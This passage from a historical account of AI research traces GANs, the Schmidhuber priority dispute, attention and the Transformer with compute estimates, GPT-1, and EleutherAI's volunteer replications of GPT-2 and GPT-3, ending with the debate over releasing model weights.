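Other researchers took about a year to produce substantial follow-up work. Goodfellow told Bauman that he first saw real momentum in LAPGAN, by Remi Denton, Soumith Chintala and colleagues. LAPGAN used several GANs in sequence to add finer and finer detail to a picture. In November 2015, Alec Radford and two colleagues released DCGAN, which generated a high-resolution picture in one step.

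DCGAN, which generated convincing pictures of bedrooms, was mostly a careful choice of existing parts. Radford and his colleagues used convolutional layers throughout and dropped the pooling layers that AlexNet had relied on. They added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to keep their average and spread steady during training, and trained the network with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

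Arithmetic on the random inputs also changed the pictures in meaningful ways. Subtracting the inputs for a man without glasses from those for a man with glasses, then adding those for a woman without glasses, gave pictures of a woman with glasses. By the end of 2016, most GANs were at least loosely based on DCGAN.

Pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 categories were much harder to generate than bedrooms, which all look fairly similar. In his 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow showed generated ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. People could assign few of them to a category, and many of the animals had the wrong number of body parts.

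Companies produced the best-known GANs of 2018. Three researchers at Nvidia developed StyleGAN, which generated portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and took about a week to train on a server with eight of the company's V100 GPUs. Three people at Google's DeepMind developed BigGAN, which could generate pictures in all of ImageNet's categories. Both teams were as small as AlexNet's. Most versions of BigGAN trained for one to two days on 128 to 512 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip built for neural networks. A well-funded university group could have obtained StyleGAN's server, but BigGAN's larger runs needed part of a data centre.

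People outside the companies could still use the results. In 2019 Philip Wang used StyleGAN to make *This Person Does Not Exist*, a website that shows faces of imaginary people.

In the early 2020s, diffusion models replaced GANs as the leading method. They turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps, and their basic training needs no second network working against the first. Goodfellow believes GANs lost their lead largely because of the difficulty his fellow students had pointed out in the bar. Some image generators still include adversarial training as one component.

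### Schmidhuber's claim of priority

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory had built DanNet, argues that he published the principle behind GANs more than twenty years earlier. The dispute began during peer review, when an anonymous NIPS referee asked how GANs differed from predictability minimisation (PM), a method Schmidhuber had published in 1992. The referee suggested calling them "inverse PM". In a 2017 reply copied on Stack Exchange, Goodfellow identified the referee as Schmidhuber.

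Predictability minimisation also has two networks. One turns data into a set of features, and the other predicts each feature from the rest. Training pushes the first network towards features that the second cannot predict, so that each feature carries separate information. In the conference paper, Goodfellow and colleagues replied that competition in Schmidhuber's method only supplements another task, whereas in a GAN it is the whole training signal. They added that his networks compete over single numbers rather than whole pictures, and that his method is not a minimax game, in which one player minimises the same function that the other maximises. In 2017 Goodfellow still saw no significant connection between the two methods. He had asked the conference organisers to have a committee judge the complaint, but they told him no such process existed.

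Schmidhuber (2019) disputes the point about minimax games and bases a broader claim on his 1990 work on artificial curiosity. In that scheme, one network generates outputs and another predicts their effects, and each minimises the function that the other maximises. He argues that this scheme is a GAN if the effect is 1 when an output belongs to a given set and 0 when it doesn't. The paper *Deep neural network representation and Generative Adversarial Learning* also credits the minimax concept behind GANs to his 1990 work.

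Schmidhuber appears to be right that predictability minimisation is a minimax game, since by his description one network minimises the function that the other maximises. But that method turns data into features, while a GAN turns random numbers into data. His argument from artificial curiosity is stronger, though it concerns the form of the game and does not show that anyone had generated realistic pictures this way before 2014.

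Olli Niemitalo, who was not a neural network researcher, had also come close to the idea. In a 2010 blog post, which he reproduces on Stack Exchange, he proposed filling in missing parts of a picture with a generator trained against a classifier that learns to tell generated patches from real ones. He had no time to try it, and an expert who looked at the idea told him that training two networks was not cost-effective when one could do the job. Goodfellow's fellow students raised a similar objection four years later, but he had working code and a suitable GPU, so he could test the idea the same night.

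## Attention and the Transformer

In September 2014, three months after the GAN paper, another small group at the Université de Montréal published an idea that today's language models depend on. Dzmitry Bahdanau was an intern from a university in Bremen, Kyunghyun Cho worked in the Montréal laboratory, and Yoshua Bengio ran it. They wanted a single neural network to translate English into French.

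Neural translators of the time had an encoder and a decoder, both recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. After each word, a recurrent network combines that word with its hidden state, a stored list of numbers, to produce the next hidden state. The encoder turned the whole English sentence into one list of a thousand numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and the decoder produced the French from that list alone.

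Older translation networks lost part of the meaning of long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) give the example of a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, based on his status as a health care worker. One such network's French translation made the right depend on his state of health.

Their remedy was to keep the encoder's hidden states for every word. Before the decoder produces each French word, a small network scores every position in the English sentence against the decoder's current state. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the encoder's states. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights for "zone" fell mostly on "Area", two words further along. The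 weights vary smoothly, so gradient descent can train the scoring network together with the rest of the model.

The group measured quality with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. Moses, a conventional system that assembles translations from stored phrases, scored higher, at 33.3. But the network's vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without words outside that vocabulary, the network scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6, even though Moses was also trained on 418 million words of extra text.

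Each model trained on a single GPU. Four of the five took between 108 and 113 hours, and the best took 252. The longest run would have used about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about seven times the compute used to train AlexNet, at 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP per second, the rate the Transformer's developers later assumed for a card of the same generation. Like the GAN team, the group used Theano and the public computers of Compute Canada and Calcul Québec.

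Bahdanau described the origin of the idea in an email reproduced in Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* He had first tried moving two "cursors" through the English and French sentences, but this was too complicated to finish during his internship. Then he remembered how his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts during translation exercises in his English lessons at school, and he decided to let the network learn where to put the cursor. It worked on the first try. The group hurried to publish because they knew Ilya Sutskever, by then at Google, was ahead of them with a translation model that ran on eight GPUs. Bengio supplied the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

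Schmidhuber also claims priority for attention, based on a 1992 paper in which one network sets the weights of another. Later researchers showed that a simplified form of attention is mathematically equivalent to that scheme. Turing Post found no evidence that the paper influenced the Montréal group, and Bahdanau says the group arrived at the idea independently. He also thinks attention was inevitable once GPUs were fast enough.

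### How the Transformer works

Bahdanau's network still had to read one word at a time. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network needs the second hidden state before it can compute the third, so training time grows with the length of the text. The backward pass is also sequential, and computing one step at a time leaves much of a GPU idle.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Google, introduced the Transformer, which keeps the attention mechanism of earlier recurrent models but drops the recurrence. In the smaller "base" version, each token enters as a list of 512 numbers. Without recurrence, the network has no information about word order, so it adds a second list of 512 numbers that depends only on the token's position.

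The network then multiplies each token's list by three sets of learned weights to get three shorter lists, its query, key and value. To update a token, the program compares that token's query with the key of every token in the sentence. The closer the match, the more of the other token's value goes into the result. For all tokens together, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

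Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, found by multiplying the query and the key number by number and adding up the products. d_k is the length of a key, which is 64 in the base version.

Softmax turns scores into weights by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three tokens' values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.2.

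Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the length of the keys. If the numbers in the queries and keys are random with a typical size of 1, a sum of 64 products has a typical size of 8. Without the division, the scores in the example might be 16, 8 and 0, and softmax would give the first token more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Small changes to the scores would then hardly alter the output, so gradient descent would have almost no slope to follow. The hyperbolic tangent caused the same problem in networks before AlexNet.

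The base version runs eight of these calculations in parallel. Each one, called a head, has its own learned weights, so different heads can pick up different relations between words. The BLEU score was 0.9 lower with a single head and 0.4 lower with 32. After attention, each token passes separately through two fully connected layers with a ReLU between them. The encoder and decoder each stack six such blocks, and the decoder's blocks also attend to the encoder's output.

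The program doesn't have to finish one token before it starts the next, so a GPU can process the whole sentence at once. The decoder can also train this way because the correct translation is already known. A mask sets the scores for later words to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, so the network can't copy the answer. In use, the decoder has no finished translation to work from, so it still produces one token at a time.

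Self-attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs. "Attention Is All You Need" lists roughly n²d operations for a self-attention layer and nd² for a recurrent layer, where n is the number of tokens and d is how many numbers represent each token. In the base Transformer, where d is 512, a self-attention layer therefore needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-token text.

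### Eight GPUs and the cost table

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours. The "big" model had 213 million and took three and a half days. The paper compares them with earlier translation systems, some of them ensembles, which combine several trained networks as AlexNet's winning entry did:

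| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | FLOP, English–German | FLOP, English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts (Google) | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
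| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

"Attention Is All You Need" claims better translations with a fraction of the training compute, but compared with earlier single networks, each of its models achieved both on only one of the two languages. For German, the base model beat every earlier system with about a third of the compute of the least compute-intensive rival in the table. The big model scored higher still but used as much compute as a single GNMT network. For French, the base model scored below all the others, while the big model beat the best earlier single network with about a fifth of its compute.

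The paper also gives two French scores, 41.8 in the abstract and the table and 41.0 in the results section. The lower one would put the big model below both ensembles. Niki Parmar, a member of the team, recalled that the French numbers arrived about five minutes before they submitted the paper, so the 41.0 may be left over from an earlier draft.

The compute figures are probably too high. The team used the hardware method and assumed 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second for each P100, about 90 per cent of the card's peak and well above the usual 20 to 60 per cent. The shortcut for Transformers gives a second estimate. Each training step used about 25,000 tokens in each language, and the encoder handled one language and the decoder the other, so each parameter processed about 25,000 tokens per step. Over the big model's 300,000 steps, that makes

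6 × (2.13 × 10⁸) × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about 40 per cent of the published figure. The team made similarly generous assumptions about the GPUs in the other systems, so the ratios between systems are more trustworthy than the totals.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a study of 36 innovations, estimates that training all the models for *Attention Is All You Need* took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The shortcut gives a similar total of about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This covers the base and big models for both languages, plus the 18 reported variations on the base model, such as versions with more or fewer layers or without dropout. The variations account for half of the total. One machine could have trained all of these models in about two and a half weeks.

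Barnett treats such totals as lower bounds on the compute that researchers used, because papers leave out failed experiments, but not on the compute an innovation requires, because a team with less hardware could have used less. "Attention Is All You Need" mentions "countless model variants" but reports only 18. A single machine could train about 60 base models in a month, but the team never published how many trials it ran or how many machines it used.

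### A small team inside a large company

Eight people wrote "Attention Is All You Need". According to its first footnote, they contributed equally and are listed in random order. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer contributed scaled attention scores, multiple attention heads and the method for representing position. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tested variants, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote much of tensor2tensor, the library that replaced the team's original code.

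In later interviews, the participants said that nobody in management had ordered the project. Uszkoreit had published a smaller experiment with self-attention in 2016 with three colleagues, who then applied it in Google's products. He wanted to take the idea further and suggested it over lunch to Polosukhin, who needed a fast way to answer questions typed into the search engine. Vaswani, who worked in the building next door, heard about it too. Kaiser and Gomez, an undergraduate on an internship that Google meant for doctoral students, merged their related project with this one.

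Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, joined by chance. According to the Financial Times article *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, he overheard Uszkoreit and Vaswani in a hallway, but he has also recalled passing Kaiser's desk and hearing Vaswani and Parmar. Uszkoreit remembers that before Shazeer joined, the model was only about as good as the best recurrent networks. Shazeer wrote his own version of the code, and the results improved sharply.

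The participants gave their accounts years later, when most of them had founded companies on the strength of this work, and they may have emphasized a chance meeting because it makes a better story than a research plan. But the 2017 footnote supports their account of who did what. Google started using the Transformer in its translation service only in 2018, which also suggests that it did not begin as a product. It counts as a small-team advance by the definition used here.

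Google's contribution was nevertheless large. It paid seven experienced researchers and engineers and an intern, and had gathered them in neighbouring buildings where they could overhear one another. Two of the three strongest earlier systems in the training-compute table were also Google's, and Shazeer had led the work on one of them. The paper credits the new library, tensor2tensor, with greatly improving the results and speeding up the research, and that library ran on TensorFlow, Google's neural-network software. The team also thanked Nal Kalchbrenner and Stephan Gouws for comments and inspiration. Kalchbrenner's ByteNet was an earlier attempt to translate without recurrence.

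The training data and several of the methods came from outside the company. The team used standard public collections from a translation contest, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for German and 36 million for French. Attention came from Montréal and dropout from Toronto, and a British university group had devised the method for splitting German words into tokens. A well-funded university laboratory could have bought a machine with eight P100 GPUs and repeated the published runs, but it would have had more trouble finding eight people with similar experience and enough spare machines for the failed attempts.

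### GPT-1, a month on one machine

Google published the Transformer's design and code, so others could build on both. At OpenAI, Sutskever, who knew the team from his years at Google, suggested that Alec Radford try the Transformer. Radford had led the work on DCGAN. This led to the first GPT model, now usually called GPT-1, in June 2018. Its paper has four authors, including Sutskever, who had also been on the AlexNet team.

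At the time, most language software learned each task from examples that people had labelled, and many tasks had few such examples. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained one network in two stages. The network first learned to predict the next token in ordinary text, which needs no labels because the text itself contains the answer. They then trained it further on a small labelled set for a particular task, such as choosing the right ending for a story.

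GPT-1 used only the decoder half of the Transformer, with 12 layers. To avoid designing a new network for each task, the team rewrote every task as one sequence of tokens. For a multiple-choice question, the program joined the passage and question with each possible answer in turn and scored each result.

The model set new records on 9 of 12 datasets. It raised the record for choosing the right story ending from 77.6 to 86.5 per cent, and the record on questions from Chinese school English exams from 53.3 to 59.0. It did worse than an older recurrent network on one dataset with only 2,490 examples, scoring 56.0 against 61.7. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, among others, had already applied two-stage training to recurrent networks, and the paper cites their work.

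In its announcement, OpenAI called the first stage expensive because it took a month on eight GPUs, while many earlier approaches trained on one. OpenAI estimated the compute at about 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, based on a peak of 12 × 10¹² FLOP per second per card and the same assumed 33 per cent utilization as for AlexNet. OpenAI wrote the card's name as "P600", almost certainly a slip for Nvidia's P6000, since the P600's peak is about a tenth of the stated rate.

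A count of operations gives a similar answer. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 116 million parameters. The training text was BooksCorpus, an existing collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. If its 5 gigabytes amount to about a billion tokens, 100 passes through them take

6 × (1.16 × 10⁸) × 10¹¹ ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

That is about seven times the count for the big Transformer, and it again covers only the final run. Most of the other experiments used machines with four or eight GPUs.

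OpenAI trained GPT-1 on what it described as "commodity hardware (a single 8 GPU machine)" and expected more compute and more text to improve the results. GPT-1 was the last model in the series trained on a single such machine. OpenAI trained its 2019 successor, GPT-2, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, at a cost of about $43,000 according to figures quoted by Willison (2026).

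## Volunteers who rebuilt GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 was the first model in the series that OpenAI held back. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but cited concerns about malicious use and released only a much smaller version with 124 million parameters. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, while it studied possible misuse with outside partners.

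Researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release because few people had argued for it carefully, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI had chosen wrongly. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* disputed the common view that access to AI is good in itself.

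### Two copies of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, set out to copy the largest version of GPT-2 that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he writes that he had never worked with a Transformer or with Google's TPUs. Google lent him the chips through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, which gives researchers free access to TPUs. Whenever he ran short, he told the programme's staff, who usually gave him what he asked for. He eventually had 512 TPU v3 cores for about a week, which by his account was a more powerful machine than OpenAI had used. He worked about 200 hours on the project and spent €600 to €800 of his own money on preparing data and testing code.

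OpenAI had not published its training code, so Leahy had to guess some of the settings. He also collected his own web pages and replaced the usual training algorithm, Adam, with one that needed less memory.

Leahy promised to release the model on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, persuaded him that a release would set a bad precedent for later, more dangerous models, and he did not release it. His copy performed much worse than the original on many measures.

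Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released theirs that August. They had no experience with language models either. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model, and kept most of its settings. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again supplied it free. On most datasets, their copy's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was similar to GPT-2's.

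The two students gave two reasons for releasing their copy of GPT-2. First, OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and they had just copied it as beginners. Second, defenders needed such models because they were the best available tool for detecting text generated by other models. The first reason is only partly convincing. The students had shown that the work did not take rare skill, but they still needed Grover's code and $50,000 worth of someone else's computing.

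OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It said it wanted to help people detect the model's output and to complete a test of staged release, and that it had kept to its original plan even though others had published larger models in the meantime. The cost of copying GPT-2 then fell quickly. By May 2024, anyone who rented a server with eight GPUs could train the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

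### A chat server with borrowed TPUs

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its main novelty was few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input without further training. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model over the internet. It also reported results for seven smaller versions, and the volunteers later compared their own models against these results.

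In July, members of a machine-learning server on Discord, a chat service, were joking about building their own GPT-3. Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs. Leo Gao replied to one of Leahy's messages with "this but unironically", and the two of them and Sid Black opened a separate server, first called LibreAI and then EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. EleutherAI wrote in its account of the first year that they hadn't expected to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

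The volunteers first needed training text, because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's. They found much of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, very poor, and spent months assembling their own collection. They published it at the turn of the year as the Pile, in a paper with twelve authors. It holds 825 gibibytes of text (about 886 billion bytes) from 22 sources, including scientific papers, US court opinions, patents, Wikipedia, computer code from GitHub, film subtitles, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and several collections of books.

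Microsoft and Nvidia soon used data from the Pile, the volunteers' dataset, to train a model with 530 billion parameters. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model about the size of GPT-3, privately confirmed that they had also trained on the Pile.

The Pile also led to copyright disputes. One component, Books3, came from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated e-books, and in August 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had it taken offline. In July 2024 Proof News and Wired reported that another component contained the subtitles of more than 170,000 YouTube videos. A month later a group of authors sued the AI company Anthropic for training on pirated books. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, which contains only text whose licences permit training.

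### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

Black, Gao, Leahy, Stella Biderman and Phil Wang developed GPT-Neo, the group's first set of models, on Google's TPUs. They had to use Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure and poorly documented library, to split a large model across many chips. They regarded the versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters as practice for something far bigger, and left the finished weights on a hard drive for several months. When they released the weights on 21 March 2021, the attention surprised them.

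GPT-J followed in June 2021 and was close to a two-person project. Ben Wang wrote new training software, and Aran Komatsuzaki advised on the design of the experiments and wrote the announcement. The model has 6.05 billion parameters and was trained on 402 billion tokens from the Pile. InfoQ (2021) reported that training took about five weeks on 256 TPU v3 cores and was 125 per cent more efficient than GPT-Neo's. If that means 2.25 times as many useful operations per second, the largest GPT-Neo would also have needed about five weeks on those chips, even though its training required less than half as much computation.

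In GPT-J's documentation, EleutherAI lists the accuracy of its models next to the figures OpenAI had reported for GPT-3 models of similar size:

| Model | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 57.2% | 55.0% | 48.9% | 71.1% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 54.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 62.2% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 67.1% | 62.3% | 62.8% | 75.6% |
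| GPT-J 6B | 69.7% | 65.3% | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 70.3% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3 175B | 76.2% | 70.2% | 78.9% | 81.0% |

In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, and in Winogrande it must choose which of two nouns a sentence refers to. HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense about everyday events and physical objects. Random guessing scores about 50 per cent on Winogrande and PIQA, 25 on HellaSwag and close to zero on LAMBADA.

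The GPT-Neo models trailed their GPT-3 counterparts by 3 to 7 points, although the larger GPT-Neo model used about 40 per cent more compute than OpenAI's version. GPT-J scored within 1.5 points of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on all four tests and slightly beat it on one. EleutherAI and OpenAI ran the tests differently, so gaps of about a point mean little. But the result was also close when EleutherAI ran its own tests on Curie, an OpenAI model it believed to be the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

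Google got nothing obvious in return for the chips. In June 2021, in *Import AI 253*, Clark (2021) called it "quite mysterious" that the company was supplying compute for these copies without acknowledging it. Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, wondered whether Google wanted such models to spread across the open internet.

### GPT-NeoX-20B

In January 2021, EleutherAI announced an agreement with CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. CoreWeave would provide the GPUs needed to train a model as large as GPT-3. In exchange, the volunteers would thank the company prominently, make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. No money changed hands, but CoreWeave could later sell access to the models, and it wanted to break what Biderman called Microsoft's monopoly.

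By the spring, the new training software could handle a model with 175 billion parameters, and Leahy told The Batch that the full model might be ready as early as August. A worldwide shortage of GPUs then delayed the hardware until the autumn. The group had twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, and settled for a model with 20 billion parameters.

Training took 1,830 hours, or 76 days. The team wanted to keep a copy of the weights from every stage but had not set aside enough disk space, so someone had to move files by hand, and the run crashed each time they forgot. Black and colleagues also found a bug too late to restart training, though it made no difference in small tests. Trying out different settings at full size was impractical, so they took many of them from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. For the learning rate, or step size, they chose a value between those of two GPT-3 models.

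Only five of the paper's 17 authors are credited with building the training system, and Black was the lead developer. At $2 per GPU-hour, a low rental price for the time, the final training run would have cost about $350,000. Testing, evaluation and trial runs took another 920 hours on the same machines, about half as long as the final run.

EleutherAI released the weights on 9 February 2022. Black and colleagues compared the model with two of OpenAI's, taking Curie to have 6.7 billion parameters and Davinci 175 billion. None of the models saw worked examples first:

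| Test | GPT-J 6B | GPT-NeoX-20B | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.3% | 72.0% | 69.3% | 75.2% |
| Winogrande | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.9% | 69.9% |
| PIQA | 75.2% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 79.1% |
| School science (ARC, hard set) | 34.0% | 38.0% | 33.4% | 43.5% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 17.0% | 25.9% | 19.6% | 40.9% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6% | 68.0% | 7.6% | 58.0% |

GPT-NeoX-20B scores between the two OpenAI models on most of these tests, as its size would suggest. It trails Davinci by a little in common sense and by a lot in general knowledge, but beats it in subtraction. Black and colleagues suspect that the many equations in the Pile explain the subtraction result, and warn readers not to take it as evidence of general skill in arithmetic.

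The GPT-3 model closest in size to GPT-NeoX-20B has 13 billion parameters, and OpenAI did not sell access to it. OpenAI reported that it scored 72.5 per cent on LAMBADA, 67.9 on Winogrande and 78.5 on PIQA, all slightly higher than GPT-NeoX-20B. The volunteers may therefore have needed a larger model to get similar results, although differences in testing could account for gaps of this size. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than Meta's open model with 13 billion parameters in 22 of 32 comparisons and worse in four.

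### What share of GPT-3's compute the volunteers reached

The shortcut for Transformers gives an estimate for all three models. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

For GPT-J the sum is

6 × (6.05 × 10⁹) × (4.02 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

GPT-NeoX-20B took 150,000 training steps of 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (4.72 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²² FLOP.

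GPT-J, released a year after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, took just under 5 per cent of GPT-3's compute to train. GPT-NeoX-20B, released 20 months after the paper, took 18 per cent.

For GPT-NeoX-20B, the hardware method gives about 30 per cent more computation than the count. Each of the 96 GPUs sustained 117 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which makes 7.4 × 10²² FLOP over 1,830 hours. The difference probably arose because the program saved memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and computing them again in the backward pass. This adds about 2 operations per parameter per token to the 6 in the formula, which raises the count to 7.6 × 10²² FLOP. EleutherAI's later history of the project gives 400 billion tokens instead of 472 billion, which would lower the share to 15 per cent, but the agreement between the two methods favours the higher token figure.

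These calculations also show why the group never trained a model with 175 billion parameters. At the speed they achieved, 96 GPUs would have needed about 14 months to match GPT-3's compute. Volunteers with day jobs would have had to keep a run going from November 2021 to January 2023. After the February release, several leading members left for paid work, and others put their time into projects elsewhere. EleutherAI later explained that it was hard to keep unpaid people who were learning skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. By then other organisations were also releasing models as large as GPT-3, which had been the group's goal.

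Meta's OPT-175B came first, in May 2022. Meta trained it for about two months on 992 A100s, each with twice the memory of EleutherAI's. Its engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. OPT's paper has 19 authors, only two more than GPT-NeoX-20B's, so the number of researchers doesn't explain the difference in scale. Meta had paid staff to monitor the run and ten times as many GPUs. Meta gave the full weights only to researchers who applied for them.

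BLOOM, released that July, came closer to what the volunteers had planned. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, coordinated the year-long BigScience project, whose more than a thousand participants included Biderman and other EleutherAI members. Several hundred participants contributed to BLOOM. The French state provided 384 A100s on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, for about three and a half months, a grant worth roughly €3 million. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. By the same shortcut, its training took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3's, and it used about six times as many GPU-hours as GPT-NeoX-20B. Volunteers had reached GPT-3's size a little over two years after its publication, but with hundreds of contributors and a government's supercomputer.

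### The argument over releasing the weights

In a 2021 post, EleutherAI argued that releasing such models contributed to safety because some safety research is possible only with the weights. Interpretability research, for example, studies the calculations inside a network, but customers who pay for access over the internet see only the answers. The group considered models the size of GPT-3 safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived, since GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. It also said that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might be able to do.

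Researchers used the models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, for example, measured how often GPT-Neo and GPT-J repeat passages of their training text word for word. They could do this because both the weights and the Pile were public. They found that larger models repeat more of the text. But EleutherAI said it received no serious requests for the partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B, which it offered to anyone who asked because they might show how abilities develop during training.

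Its second argument was that more than 99 per cent of the harm from GPT-3 had been done on the day OpenAI published the paper, which showed everyone that the method worked, and that if unpaid volunteers could build such a model with donated chips, anyone could. Leahy had already told VentureBeat that models like GPT-3 would become a commodity regardless of what his group did. Later events only partly support this argument. Several companies built similar models within two years, but the volunteers, who had the published method, free chips and capable engineers, stopped at 18 per cent of GPT-3's compute. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, and people without a large sponsor had to do without a model of that size until 2022.

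The group also described withholding models as security through obscurity. It saw language models as a "Photoshop for text" and thought society would have to learn to deal with forged text as it had with forged pictures. Black and colleagues added that governments and large companies already had such models and were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm.

The main objection to releasing a model is that nobody can undo it. OpenAI can close a customer's account or change how its model responds. EleutherAI can't take GPT-J back from the people who have downloaded it, and it couldn't stop the user who retrained it on posts from the web forum 4chan and published the result as GPT-4chan. This matters a great deal if someone discovers a dangerous use a year after the release. EleutherAI accepts the point in principle, as its promise about the quadrillion-parameter model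 shows. People still disagree about how capable a model must be before the risk outweighs the benefit to research, and about who should decide that. Black and colleagues wrote that their case for release depended on the circumstances, above all that the leading laboratories already had stronger models and would learn little from theirs.

The founders went different ways. In March 2022, Leahy and Black started Conjecture, an AI safety research company. Its policy was not to publish findings it considered dangerous, and Leahy has since campaigned for limits on the development of more powerful AI. Gao joined OpenAI to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Biderman stayed and has continued to argue for openness. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, she argued that closed models are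 no safer than open ones and that their dangers are merely hidden. She also asked for more public computing and pointed out that no American university had ever trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more.

EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023 and no longer tries to match the largest models. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff. It maintains a widely used program for testing language models and Pythia, a family of smaller models published with copies saved throughout their training. To address the objection that a release cannot be undone, it also develops safeguards meant to keep working after someone downloads a model and trains it further. In 2025, EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that removing dangerous topics from a model's training text made the model less able to give harmful information but no worse at other tasks.

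## Latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion

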